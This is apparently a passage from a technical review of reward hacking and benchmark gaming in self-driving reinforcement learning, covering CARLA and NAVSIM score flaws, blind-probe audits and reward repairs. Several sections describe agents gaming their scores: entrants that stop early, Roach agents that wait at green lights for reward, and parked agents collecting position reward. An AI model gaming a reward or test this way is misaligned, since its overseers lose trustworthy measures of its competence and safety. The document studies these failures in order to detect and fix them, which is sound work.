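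California has dropped its requirement for disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies must instead report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably. Stakeholders had asked for this change to avoid reporting routine takeovers. The new reports may miss reward hacking, though, because a policy that cuts a corner for reward is working as trained.

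The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists hard braking and immobilised vehicles among the new safety metrics. A company could reduce its hard-braking count by making its cars brake less readily, which would not always be safer. The same rules require 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles at each phase before commercial use. Even if a car had no crashes in that distance, a reviewer could be 95% confident only that it crashes less than about once every 17,000 miles.

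In November 2026, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The cars had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This doesn't show why they did so, and the cause could lie in perception, mapping or planning as easily as in a reward.

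None of these sources traces a road crash to a learned policy exploiting its reward. That is weak evidence that no such crash has happened, because such a finding would more likely appear in federal crash investigations and recall notices. An investigator would also need the reward function and the training records, and would have to show that the dangerous manoeuvre earned more reward than a safe alternative. Counts of collisions, hard braking and system failures can't show this difference in reward.

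## Testing whether the benchmark can be fooled

Teams usually compare finished agents on a public benchmark that combines safety and progress into one score. That score is also a proxy metric and can be misleading. On one popular benchmark, a car could raise its score by stopping after a kilometre or two. On another, under one software setup, a policy that ignored all other traffic outscored a human driver.

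### CARLA's driving score

The CARLA Leaderboard, the simulator's public competition, gives each agent a driving score of $R \times P$ for each route, where $R$ is the percentage of the route completed and $P$ is a penalty factor that starts at 1. In version 2.0, every infraction multiplies $P$ by a number below 1. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets this number at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign.

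A car that drives the first 40% of its route without an infraction and then stops scores 40, which is more than the 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 scored by a car that hits two vehicles and finishes its route.

### Why stopping early raised the score

Suppose infractions arrive at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, and each multiplies the score by $p$. After $x$ kilometres, the number of infractions $N$ follows a Poisson distribution, so the average penalty factor is

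$$\mathbb{E}[p^N] = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} e^{-\lambda x}\frac{(\lambda x)^n}{n!}\,p^n = e^{-\lambda(1-p)x}.$$

Route completion grows in proportion to $x$, so the expected score is proportional to

$$S(x) = x\,e^{-\lambda(1-p)x}, \qquad S'(x) = \left[1-\lambda(1-p)x\right]e^{-\lambda(1-p)x}.$$

The expected score peaks at $x = 1/(\lambda(1-p))$, and driving further lowers it. A car that hits one vehicle per kilometre ($\lambda = 1$, $p = 0.6$) does best by stopping after 2.5 km. On a 10 km route, it scores 9.2 on average if it stops there and 1.8 if it drives to the end. For a car that hits one vehicle every 5 km, the peak is at 12.5 km, past the end of the route, so that car does best by finishing.

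The rules end a route once a car has taken no action for 180 seconds, but they list no penalty for this. The penalty for driving too slowly applies each time the car completes a quarter of the route, so a car that stops before completing the first quarter never incurs it.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked this out for TF++, an agent they entered in the 2024 CARLA competition. They estimated that infractions multiplied its score by 0.43 for every kilometre driven. The routes were about 10 km long, but if this loss is treated as steady instead of random, the score peaks at $1/\ln(1/0.43) \approx 1.18$ km. They set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 km because the inputs were only estimates. The table gives their results on CARLA's long validation routes, averaged over three evaluations. PDM-Lite is a rule-based planner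 with access to the simulator's own data.

| Agent | Stops early | Route completed | Penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF++, trained on all towns | No | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| TF++, trained on all towns | Yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| TF++, test town left out of training | No | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| TF++, test town left out of training | Yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |
| PDM-Lite | No | 92.4% | 0.44 | 40.20 |

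Stopping multiplied TF++'s score by 5.3 in one case and 3.5 in the other, although the agent drove no better. Stopping probably could not raise PDM-Lite's score, because PDM-Lite committed too few infractions per kilometre.

TF++ learned to drive by imitating PDM-Lite, but its designers added the stop afterwards. An agent that crashes early because its training reward makes crashing worthwhile has learned that behaviour, though the arithmetic is similar in both cases.

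TF++ came second in the competition, scoring 5.6 and completing 11.8% of the route. The highest score Zimmerlin and colleagues list is 6.9, from an agent that completed 18.1%. They conclude that every good entry must have stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. Low completion alone doesn't prove this, since an agent can also get stuck. But the organisers later confirmed on the CARLA Leaderboard website that participants had worked out that stopping partway scored best.

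### What has changed since

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a normalised score based on infractions per kilometre instead of total infractions. The score replaces the penalty factor $P$ with $P^{1/d}$, where $d$ is the distance driven in kilometres. A car with a steady infraction rate then has the same penalty factor however far it drives, so its score rises in proportion to distance.

CARLA chose a different remedy. Version 2.1, in use since March 2025, adds the penalties up before applying them:

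$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$. The CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* set $c_j$ at 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for hitting a vehicle. One vehicle collision leaves 59% of the score, about as much as before, but ten leave 12.5% instead of 0.6%.

The next table applies all three formulas to a car that hits one vehicle per kilometre, at random, on a 10 km route.

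| Distance driven before stopping | Version 2.0 | Normalised score | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 2.5 km | 9.2 | 15.8 | 10.9 |
| 5 km | 6.8 | 30.8 | 12.8 |
| 10 km | 1.8 | 60.8 | 13.6 |

Under version 2.1, this car no longer gains points by stopping. Driving the second half of the route adds only 0.8 points, though *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes the new formula as a strong incentive to complete the route. Stopping can still raise the score if the car would otherwise have a collision later. A car that has driven 7 km without an infraction and would hit one vehicle in the last 3 km scores 70 if it stops and 59 if it finishes.

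Scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1 are not comparable, and the older formula is still used elsewhere. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports the normalised score on CARLA's long validation routes but the official score on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes of about 150 m each. On routes that short, the multiplied penalties do little harm, because a car would have to hit about 17 vehicles per kilometre before stopping early raised its expected score.

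### NAVSIM's score

NAVSIM tests planners on recordings of real traffic. As *NAVSIM* (2024) describes it, the planner receives camera images and other sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path and scores the result:

$$\text{score} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

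- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist and is to blame, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance gained along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed could safely cover. It cannot exceed 1.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if, at any step, the car's time to collision falls below a threshold, and 1 otherwise.
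- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within set limits.

If a safe, comfortable plan covers 80% of the possible distance, it scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 92 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The same plan scores 0 if it takes the car off the road. By this formula, a car that stays parked without causing a conflict scores 7/12, or 58.

The benchmark applies the formula to each scene and then averages the scores, so multiplying the averages in a results table gives a different number, as *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out. Suppose one planner hits a vehicle and leaves the road in the same half of its scenes, while another hits a vehicle in one half and leaves the road in the other. Both average 50% on NC and on DAC, but the first can score up to 50, while the second scores 0.

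In this first version of NAVSIM, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If the car pulls into a gap that a real driver would have widened by braking, the recorded driver doesn't brake, and the simulation may register a collision. Conversely, a car that brakes sharply for no reason may get hit from behind without losing points for the collision, because the scoring doesn't treat such collisions as the car's fault.

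The test set leaves out scenes in which a car could score above 80 by holding its speed and heading. This filter cuts that simple policy's score from 79 to about 21. A small neural network that receives only the car's speed, acceleration and turn instruction is a more informative comparison, because the filter didn't target it. It scores 65.6, compared with 84.0 for TransFuser, a planner that uses cameras and laser range sensors, and 94.8 for the human recording. By January 2026, *Driving on Registers* (2026) reported a learned planner at 94.6, almost the same as the human score, so small differences among the top scores are now weak evidence of how well planners compare with people.

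### The rule that forgives a human's mistakes

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of NAVSIM, in which other vehicles react to the tested car but pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements. The score has new penalty factors for driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights, and new terms for lane keeping and comfort. A second stage tests the planner from slightly different positions to see whether it can recover from its own errors.

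They also added a forgiveness rule. If the human driver in the recording breaks a rule in a scene, the planner isn't penalized for breaking the same rule. This covers errors in the map labels and sensible exceptions, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. The forgiveness rule relies on the scorer evaluating the human's driving correctly.

### The August 2026 audit

*When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether NAVSIM v2.2 can distinguish a competent driver from one that ignores traffic. The test used all 12,146 scenes of the standard test set and the version of the score without the second stage. One blind probe, Ignore-All, drives straight ahead as if the road were empty. Another follows the route on a map but receives no information about other road users.

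With the software versions given in NAVSIM's documentation, both probes beat the human recording. Wei and colleagues then rescored every policy with a diagnostic that avoids a faulty step in the scorer.

| Policy | Documented setup | Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore-All | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| Route follower, blind to traffic | 79.2 | 45.1 |
| Human recording | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| DiffusionDrive, a learned planner (12,143 scenes) | 73.7 | 85.3 |
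| PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner | 67.1 | 86.2 |

The trigger was a numerical instability. The scorer discards the speeds in a planned path and recalculates them from the positions by solving a system of equations. On the audited machine, with older versions of the numerical libraries, the standard solver returned impossible speeds. In one scene it gave a starting speed of −491 m/s instead of about 12.5 m/s. In a check on 32 scenes, plans that should have ended about 20 m from the start ended a median of 5.1 km away in the simulation.

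This fault would have been obvious on its own. When Wei and colleagues left it in place and switched off forgiveness, the human recording and Ignore-All both scored 0.00 because all the simulated cars flew off the road.

The forgiveness rule hid the problem because the scorer put the human recording through the same calculation. The human also appeared to leave the road in almost every scene, so under the rule no one else was penalized for doing so. For Ignore-All, the rule turned failures into passes in 99.98% of the checks for leaving the road and 99.92% of those for lane keeping, but in only about 2% of collision checks, because the human's runaway car seldom hit anything.

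With those checks disabled, collisions had much more influence on the ranking, and a car that ends up kilometres away from the traffic has few collisions. Ignore-All strayed a median of 68 km from its planned path, the human recording 7.2 km, DiffusionDrive 7.1 km and PDM-Closed 4.2 km. The scores follow the same order. The setup may therefore have ranked the policies partly by how far the fault moved them off their planned paths.

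Forgiveness did not cause the instability, and it did no such damage once the speeds were correct. On a separate set of 450 scenes, Wei and colleagues kept forgiveness on and replaced only the solver. The runaway paths disappeared, and the human recording beat Ignore-All by 62.8 to 43.9. With newer libraries and the original scoring code, it won by 98.8 to 12.5. The large difference between these results suggests that the replacement solver restored the correct ranking but not accurate scores.

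No agent had learned to exploit the fault. Both probes follow fixed rules and had no training on the score. The audit found a benchmark that could have rewarded bad driving, which is different from finding a policy that had hacked it. (A team that trained its planner on the faulty score would have run that risk.)

The number of published results affected by the fault is unknown, because papers rarely list their numerical libraries. Some evidence suggests that others used sound setups. Wei and colleagues rescored one published set of plans with the newer libraries and got 41.74, matching the reported 41.7, while the faulty setup gave 0.0. They used the two-stage score for this check and did not test how blind probes rank under it.

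The separate parts of a score can also help rule out the fault. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) lists a planner that knows only the car's own motion at 64.0 on NAVSIM v2, below TransFuser at 76.7. That planner stays on the road in 77.9% of scenes, and TransFuser does so in 89.9%. With the fault, the forgiveness rule would have pushed both percentages close to 100%, so these results almost certainly came from a setup without it. It also helps to check which version of the forgiveness rule was used, since *DriveFuture* (2026) reports separate scores from before and after an official correction to the rule.

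### Matching a recorded drive

Before NAVSIM, many studies scored planners by displacement error, the average distance between the planned positions and those of a recorded human at the same moments. Unlike cross-track error, it also counts how far the car is ahead of or behind the human along the route. Researchers call this comparison with a recording open-loop testing, because the planner never faces the consequences of its own driving. In closed-loop testing, the planner drives and each decision affects what it meets next.

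A planner can score well on displacement error without seeing the road. AD-MLP receives only the car's own motion, yet it matched the best planners of its time on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. About 75% of the scenes there involve simple straight driving, according to *NAVSIM*, so continuing the present motion is usually close to what the human did. Zimmerlin and colleagues list AD-MLP's driving score in closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive as 18, with none of the 220 routes completed without an infraction.

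In the scenes that matter most, displacement error can also give a dangerous plan a better score than a safe one. Suppose a recorded driver stops 1 m short of a pedestrian. A plan that stops 1.5 m farther on hits the pedestrian, yet its error is smaller than that of a safe plan that stops 4 m earlier.

Later studies compared displacement error directly with closed-loop driving. Cao and colleagues tested 83 planners in the nuPlan simulator and found that displacement error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score, while their own two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with it. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for seven planners on CARLA routes. UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 m, and the second-worst driving score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 m and the best score, 65.9.

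Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, where −1 would mean that lower error always goes with better driving, but their printed figures give −0.14. Leaving out the planner with both the worst error and the worst score changes the correlation to +0.37. Seven planners are too few to show that no relationship exists, but the larger nuPlan comparison also suggests that there is none.

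NAVSIM's first score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score across eight planners. The main exception was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. It had the best collision, road-keeping and time-to-collision results of the eight, and Wang and colleagues attribute its lower rank on Bench2Drive to penalties for driving too slowly. Ego progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, and collision avoidance only 0.45. Collisions still matter, but all eight planners avoided at-fault collisions in 97.8% to 99.5% of scenes, which leaves little variation to correlate with the driving score.

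This comparison is between two benchmark scores, and the second benchmark can have its own faults. A high correlation shows that the two benchmarks rank planners similarly, so it can't replace checking whether bad driving can score well on either one.

### Running a blind probe

A blind probe is a deliberately ignorant policy that lacks something a good driver needs. If it scores as well as competent drivers, the score can't support the claim that an agent has that ability. Different claims call for different probes:

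| What the score should show | Probe |
|---|---|
| The agent responds to traffic | A route follower that receives no information about other road users |
| The agent uses its cameras | A planner that knows only the car's own motion |
| The agent can finish a route safely | The same agent, programmed to stop after a set distance |
| The agent makes useful progress | A parked car |

Removing one input from a real agent can also show what its score depends on. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) examined CARLA agents that receive a series of points along the lane centre, about 30 m apart. They trained one version of TransFuser with these points and another with only instructions such as "turn right". Without the points, route completion fell from 84% to 56%. The agents had learned to steer towards the next point, which brought them back to the lane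 after an error but could also make them cut a turn into the opposing lane. The driving score fell only from 39 to 32, with a spread of 8 or 9 between training runs, so someone looking only at that score could have missed the dependence on the points.

A benchmark that ranks a blind probe last may still not measure safety, since its score can separate blind drivers from sighted ones and still favour reckless driving. The size of the gap between the probe and the other planners also matters. The route follower still scored 45.1 under Wei and colleagues' diagnostic, so a score of 45 there is no evidence that a planner is aware of traffic.

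The following procedure adapts their audit to other benchmarks:

1. Write down the ability that the score should demonstrate, and build a probe without the information it requires. Fix the probe's rules in advance and don't tune them to the test scenes.
2. Check that the missing information can't reach the probe by another route. A turn instruction taken from the human's future path, for example, gives away part of the answer.
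3. Score the probe, a human recording and a competent planner on the same scenes, with the same code and library versions. If the benchmark has no human recordings, use a trusted rule-based planner.
4. Compare the policies scene by scene. When estimating uncertainty, resample whole drives, because scenes from one drive resemble each other. Wei and colleagues did this with 136 drives and put Ignore-All's lead over the human at 4.8 to 6.6 points.
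5. If the probe wins or comes close, look at each part of the score. Check that the scorer registers collisions with other road users, count the failures that forgiveness turned into passes, and look for impossible speeds or positions.
6. Change one suspected cause at a time and rescore every policy. Apply any correction to the human recording as well, or the comparison will favour one side.
7. Publish the probes' scores beside the agent's, with the benchmark version and the numerical libraries, and repeat the test after every update to either.

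## Repairing the reward and testing again

A repair changes which behaviour earns the most reward, so it can remove one fault and create another. The designer can add a penalty, replace the whole reward, limit risk separately or close a gap in the score. The evidence comes from racing games, simulators and one model car. Much of it compares finished agents that differ in several ways, so it is hard to credit an improvement to the repair alone.

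### Penalties for hitting walls and cutting corners

A progress reward with heavy discounting gives a racing agent little reason to brake, because braking loses progress now and regains it only later. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fuchs, Song and colleagues, 2020) used such a reward in a PlayStation racing game. Its discount factor reduced a reward five seconds ahead to about 40% of its value. With no penalty for touching walls, the agents did not brake for sharp bends and slid along the walls instead. A fixed penalty for contact also failed, because the agents either ignored it or braked fully and stood still, depending on the size of the penalty.

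The version that worked subtracts an amount proportional to the square of the car's speed, and so to its kinetic energy, at every step of contact. An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose a car earns 1 per metre of progress, a step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the car is sliding along a wall. Its reward per step is then:

| Speed (m/s) | No penalty | Fixed penalty of 1 | Fixed penalty of 5 | Penalty of 0.01 × speed² |
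|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −4.5 | 0.25 |

Under either fixed penalty, a car that is touching the wall gets more reward by going faster. With the small penalty, a fast slide along the wall still yields a positive reward. With the large one, any contact yields a negative reward, so an agent that cannot yet avoid the walls does best by stopping. The scaled penalty penalizes fast contact heavily and slow contact lightly, so the agent benefits from braking even before it has learned to avoid the wall.

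The scaled penalty is too small at low speed. In the example, the car still gains reward overall by sliding along the wall below 10 m/s. That hardly matters in a racing game, but a road car that hits a pedestrian at 5 m/s can injure them.

With the scaled penalty, the agent beat the fastest lap of more than 50,000 human players. It used the whole width of the track and had little margin for anything unexpected. When Fuchs and colleagues reduced the tyre grip without retraining the agent, it touched the outer edge at the end of the three sharpest bends. When they delayed its reactions by 0.1 seconds, it braked too late for the sharpest bend and hit the wall. The game's built-in driver keeps a safety margin from the walls and takes 11 seconds longer per lap.

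Cutting a corner across the grass needs a different penalty, because there may be no wall to hit. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* describes an off-course penalty for this purpose:

$$r_{\text{off}} = -(s_t - s_{t-1})\,v_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the total time the car has spent with at least three tyres outside the track limits and $v_t$ is its speed. Time multiplied by speed is distance, so the agent pays for each metre it drives off the track.

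If the penalty counted only time on the grass, a car could reduce it by crossing faster. A 30 m cut takes 2 seconds at 15 m/s and 1 second at 30 m/s, so the faster car would receive half the penalty. Multiplying time by speed gives both cars the same penalty, because each crosses 30 m of grass.

The penalty must still be large enough to outweigh the reward gained by cutting the corner. Suppose the 30 m cut replaces 40 m of centre line and the car drives at the same speed either way. By the time limit, the car that cut the corner has made 10 m more progress. If progress earns 1 point per metre, the off-course penalty must exceed a third of a point per metre to cancel that gain. It must be higher if cutting also lets the car go faster. Since the count starts at three tyres, a car can also keep two wheels over the edge for a whole bend without a penalty.

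The same agent's wall penalty also multiplies time in contact by speed. The penalty per metre of wall is therefore no higher for a hard slide than for a gentle one, whereas the kinetic-energy penalty is higher for the hard slide. The agent beat the fastest human lap in 94% to 100% of its test laps, depending on the track. These results don't isolate the effect of either penalty, because the study's ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) changed the agent's inputs and training architecture instead.

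### Paying for route completion

Adding a penalty for each bad habit produces a reward with many terms, and a car can make up for a loss on one term with a gain on another. Such rewards are still in use. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), a CARLA study, sums terms for progress, sideways error, heading error and speed, with a penalty of 500 for a collision and a bonus of 200 for arriving.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) examined how a summed reward can go wrong. They retrained Roach, a well-known CARLA agent whose reward pays for matching the speed, position and heading that a rule-based planner recommends. At a red light the recommended speed is zero, so a waiting car earns the full speed reward without risking a collision. Some Roach agents learned to wait at green lights until they turned red. Most stopped doing this with more training, but they still slowed down when approaching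 a green light, presumably to catch the next red.

CaRL's own reward is

$$r_t = \text{RC}_t \times \prod_i p_{i,t} - T.$$

Here $\text{RC}_t$ is the percentage of the route the car completed in step $t$, so a whole route is worth 100 points at most. Each factor $p_{i,t}$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the reward for a lesser fault, such as speeding, uncomfortable driving or a short time to collision. The episode ends if the car collides, runs a red light or leaves the road. The final penalty $T$ is 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 for the other endings.

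This reward still includes distance from the lane centre. Outside junctions, the distance factor falls from 1 on the centre line to 0 on the lane marking. Because this factor multiplies progress, a car parked on the centre line earns nothing. If the terms were added instead, the parked car could collect a reward for its position at every step. A car also gains nothing by waiting at a green light.

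Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards by training agents with the same algorithm and varying the mini-batch size (the number of recorded steps used for each policy update). The table gives the average CARLA driving score over five training runs and the spread between runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's summed reward | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL's reward | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

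With the larger mini-batch, the agents trained on the summed reward got stuck and did not drive at all on many routes, which earned them good rewards for position and heading. But with each reward at its better setting, CaRL's simple reward leads by only 4 points, about the spread between runs. It is therefore not clearly better in a small experiment, and it was worse at the usual mini-batch size.

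Its main advantage is that it allows much more training. With 300 million steps and still larger mini-batches, CaRL scored 64. Roach with its original settings scored 22, but it trained for only 10 million steps, so the 42-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone. CaRL collided with vehicles 85% less often than Roach, but twice as often as PDM-Lite, the rule-based planner, which scored 73 and drove more slowly.

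On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives, CaRL scored 91.3 when other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to the car being tested. The rule-based PDM-Closed scored 92.8 and 92.1.

A calculation on paper reveals a weakness in CaRL's reward. On a 1 km training route, a car that crashes halfway collects up to 50 points and loses 1, while a parked car gets 0. Dividing the crash penalty by the reward per kilometre gives 10 metres, so driving scores better than staying parked if the car covers more than 10 metres per crash. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small on purpose, so that the car would not learn to stay parked early in training. The main deterrent to crashing is losing the reward for the rest of the route, but discounting keeps that loss small. With their discount factor of 0.99 and CaRL's average speed of 16 km/h, a long stretch of remaining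 road is worth only about 4.6 points.

This weakness caused trouble in nuPlan, where every scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car completes its route sooner. Once the route was complete, the agent had no more reward to lose, and Jaeger and colleagues found that agents drove aggressively to finish quickly and took less care to avoid collisions. To fix this, they added a survival bonus worth 60 of the 100 points available in a scene. A car that stayed parked for 15 seconds would also collect all 60 points, but CaRL did not learn to do this, and by nuPlan's measure it made adequate progress in 99% of scenes. One likely reason is that each scene starts with the car already moving at the human driver's speed.

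Whether a repair works can depend on the simulator. In a further variant, Jaeger and colleagues replaced some of the multiplied factors with added terms, weighted as in nuPlan's own score, and doubled the training. The nuPlan scores rose to 93.9 and 93.1. In early trials in CARLA, the same kind of reward made performance worse, because the agents could earn the reward terms for speed limits, comfort and time to collision by not driving.

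### When the path is also an input

Changing the reward may not stop a behavior if the agent's inputs encourage it. CaRL's early agents saw their planned route drawn on a map, including exactly where to change lanes. Even when the reward allowed them to choose another lane, they mostly followed the drawn route, and sometimes changed lanes into other vehicles.

Jaeger and colleagues then drew the route only inside junctions and let the agent see further in every direction. The rate of vehicle collisions fell from 1.41 to 0.91, while the rate of wrong turns and other route deviations rose from 0.00 to 0.30. The driving score fell from 41 to 31 because the agents completed less of their routes. Longer training recovered much of that loss. The wider view may account for some of the reduction in collisions. Still, a reviewer looking only at route-following would have missed that the agents that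 never left their route hit more vehicles.

### Limiting the expected cost of unsafe driving

A constraint separates safety from the reward. The agent has to maximise its return $J_r$ while keeping a second total, its expected safety cost $J_c$, at or below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

If the cost signal is 1 for a crash and 0 for everything else, and there is no discounting, then $J_c$ is the share of runs that end in a crash. A limit of 0.01 allows one crash in 100 runs. The designer chooses that rate directly instead of guessing which crash penalty would produce it.

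Training usually handles the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight $\lambda$ that it adjusts as it goes:

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; -J_r(\pi) + \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ works like a crash penalty that adjusts automatically. If the agent crashes in 6% of runs and the limit is 1%, $\lambda$ rises and the penalty for each crash increases. When the rate drops below 1%, $\lambda$ falls and the agent can give more weight to speed.

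Fischer and colleagues used a more detailed cost function on their simulated highway. It uses a safety index that rises as the gap to another vehicle shrinks or closes faster, and it penalizes the agent if an unsafe situation doesn't improve. Their multiplier also varies with the situation, so the same mistake can be penalized more heavily in a tight gap than on an empty road. By the end of training, the constrained policy failed less than half as often as one trained with the same algorithm but without the constraint.

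They then combined the policy with model predictive control, a conventional method that plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. Their version finds only the best plan close to its starting guess, so the learned policy supplies a different guess, which can lead to a safer plan, such as passing a slow vehicle on the other side. In light traffic, 22% of the combination's runs ended in a collision or off the road, compared with 31% for the learned policy alone and 63% for the conventional planner alone. This is a large improvement, but a 22% failure rate in light traffic is still far from safe.

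A constraint can hide several faults:

- **Discounted costs:** with a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 200 counts as only 0.13 of a crash. An agent that crashed at that step in 7% of its runs would still meet a limit of 0.01.
- **Parking:** a parked car meets any limit on crashes it causes, so the reward has to make driving worthwhile.
- **Gaps in the cost:** Fischer and colleagues' index ignores how fast the car is gaining on a vehicle in another lane, so it can miss the danger until one of them changes lane.

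A constraint also doesn't guarantee safety while the agent is learning. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained one agent on a simulated off-road task with a Lagrange multiplier on failures. It rolled over 273 times during training, compared with 287 for the same algorithm without a constraint.

### Learning from the worst outcomes

In RACER, the agent judges an action by its worst likely outcomes instead of its average outcome. It uses conditional value at risk, which at a caution setting of 0.9 is the average of the worst tenth of returns.

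Suppose a fast approach to a bend returns 100 in 95% of attempts and 0 in the other 5%, when the car rolls over. A slower approach always returns 90. An ordinary agent, which maximizes average return, prefers the fast approach because it averages 95. A risk-sensitive agent that maximizes the average over the worst tenth of attempts prefers the slow approach, because half of the worst tenth of fast attempts end in a rollover, which brings their average down to 50.

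Early in training, the agent has too little data to estimate how often a manoeuvre ends badly. RACER therefore trains several networks to predict the spread of returns and pools their predictions. In unfamiliar situations their predictions differ more, which adds low returns to the pool and makes the agent more cautious. RACER also starts with a low speed limit and raises it only when the predicted worst outcomes at higher speeds are good enough.

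Stachowicz and Levine tested this on a physical 1:10-scale car and in simulation. The failures in the table happened during training.

| Test | Method | Failures | Final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical model car | Standard algorithm | 4 | 2.92 |
| Physical model car | RACER | 2 | 3.32 |
| Simulated flat ground | Standard algorithm | 287 | 5.87 |
| Simulated flat ground | RACER | 69 | 6.81 |
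| Simulated bumpy ground | Standard algorithm | 363 | 4.23 |
| Simulated bumpy ground | RACER | 100 | 4.59 |

On the physical car, two of the standard algorithm's failures happened above 2 m/s and none of RACER's did. Those counts are too small to establish much alone, but the simulated results, each averaged over five training runs, agree with them. Being more cautious also made the final agents faster. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that frequent failures distort the predictions an ordinary agent learns from.

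Performance fell sharply when the caution setting was 0.95 or higher. The method also does little about very rare crashes. If the fast approach failed once in 1,000 attempts, the worst tenth of those attempts would still average 99, and the agent would choose the fast approach over the slow one. Stachowicz and Levine say that RACER does not provide the true safety constraint that a full-sized car would need.

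The method also relies on a sound reward. In the simulated driving tasks, a rollover ended the episode with zero reward, so crashes produced the lowest returns. If a reward subtracted points at every step, the lowest returns could come from long drives instead of crashes. A risk-sensitive agent would then have an even stronger reason than an ordinary agent to crash early.

### Closing gaps in a score used for training

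Some teams train directly on a benchmark's score, so any gap in the score is also a gap in the reward. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identified two such gaps in a score for planners on recorded Waymo drives. Human raters grade up to three possible paths for each scene, and the score depends on how close the planned path comes to them.

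The first gap is that the score checks the planned position only at 3 and 5 seconds. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 20 m between those checks, so a planned path could swerve out of the lane and back without losing points. Lu and colleagues added checks at 1, 2 and 4 seconds for training.

The second gap is that the score counts only the best match among the rated paths, so the agent can fit whichever highly rated path is easiest. The training version combines all the matches and gives more weight to the paths that raters preferred. For example, ratings of 9, 8 and 6 could give weights of roughly 70%, 26% and 4%. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the agent cannot change them by moving its path.

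Combining the matches could create another loophole. If one rated path passes to the left of an obstacle and another to the right, a plan that runs between them, toward the obstacle, may earn partial credit for both. Even checking the plan at every second can miss a short swerve between checks.

The whole method, which also trains the planner to propose a wider range of manoeuvres, raised the score on held-out scenes from 7.70 to 8.21. Human drivers score 8.13. This result doesn't show whether the extra checks stopped the drift, because Lu and colleagues tested the planner with the original score, which still evaluates the planned path only at 3 and 5 seconds. To test the repair, a reviewer would need to measure the path between those times.

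### Returning to an expert's trajectory

Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, returned to rewarding closeness to a line, in this case the recorded path of a human driver. Their distance $\delta_t$ is the displacement error at each step, the gap between the agent and the human at the same moment. The reward is

$$r_t = 0.7\,e^{-\delta_t/(3\kappa_t)} + 0.3\,e^{-|v_t - v_t^{\text{human}}|/4},$$

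where $\kappa_t$ is the distance the human covered in the last step. If the human moved 1 m and the agent is 1 m away, the position term is worth 72% of its maximum. If the human moved 2 m, the same error leaves 85%, so the reward is more tolerant at higher speeds.

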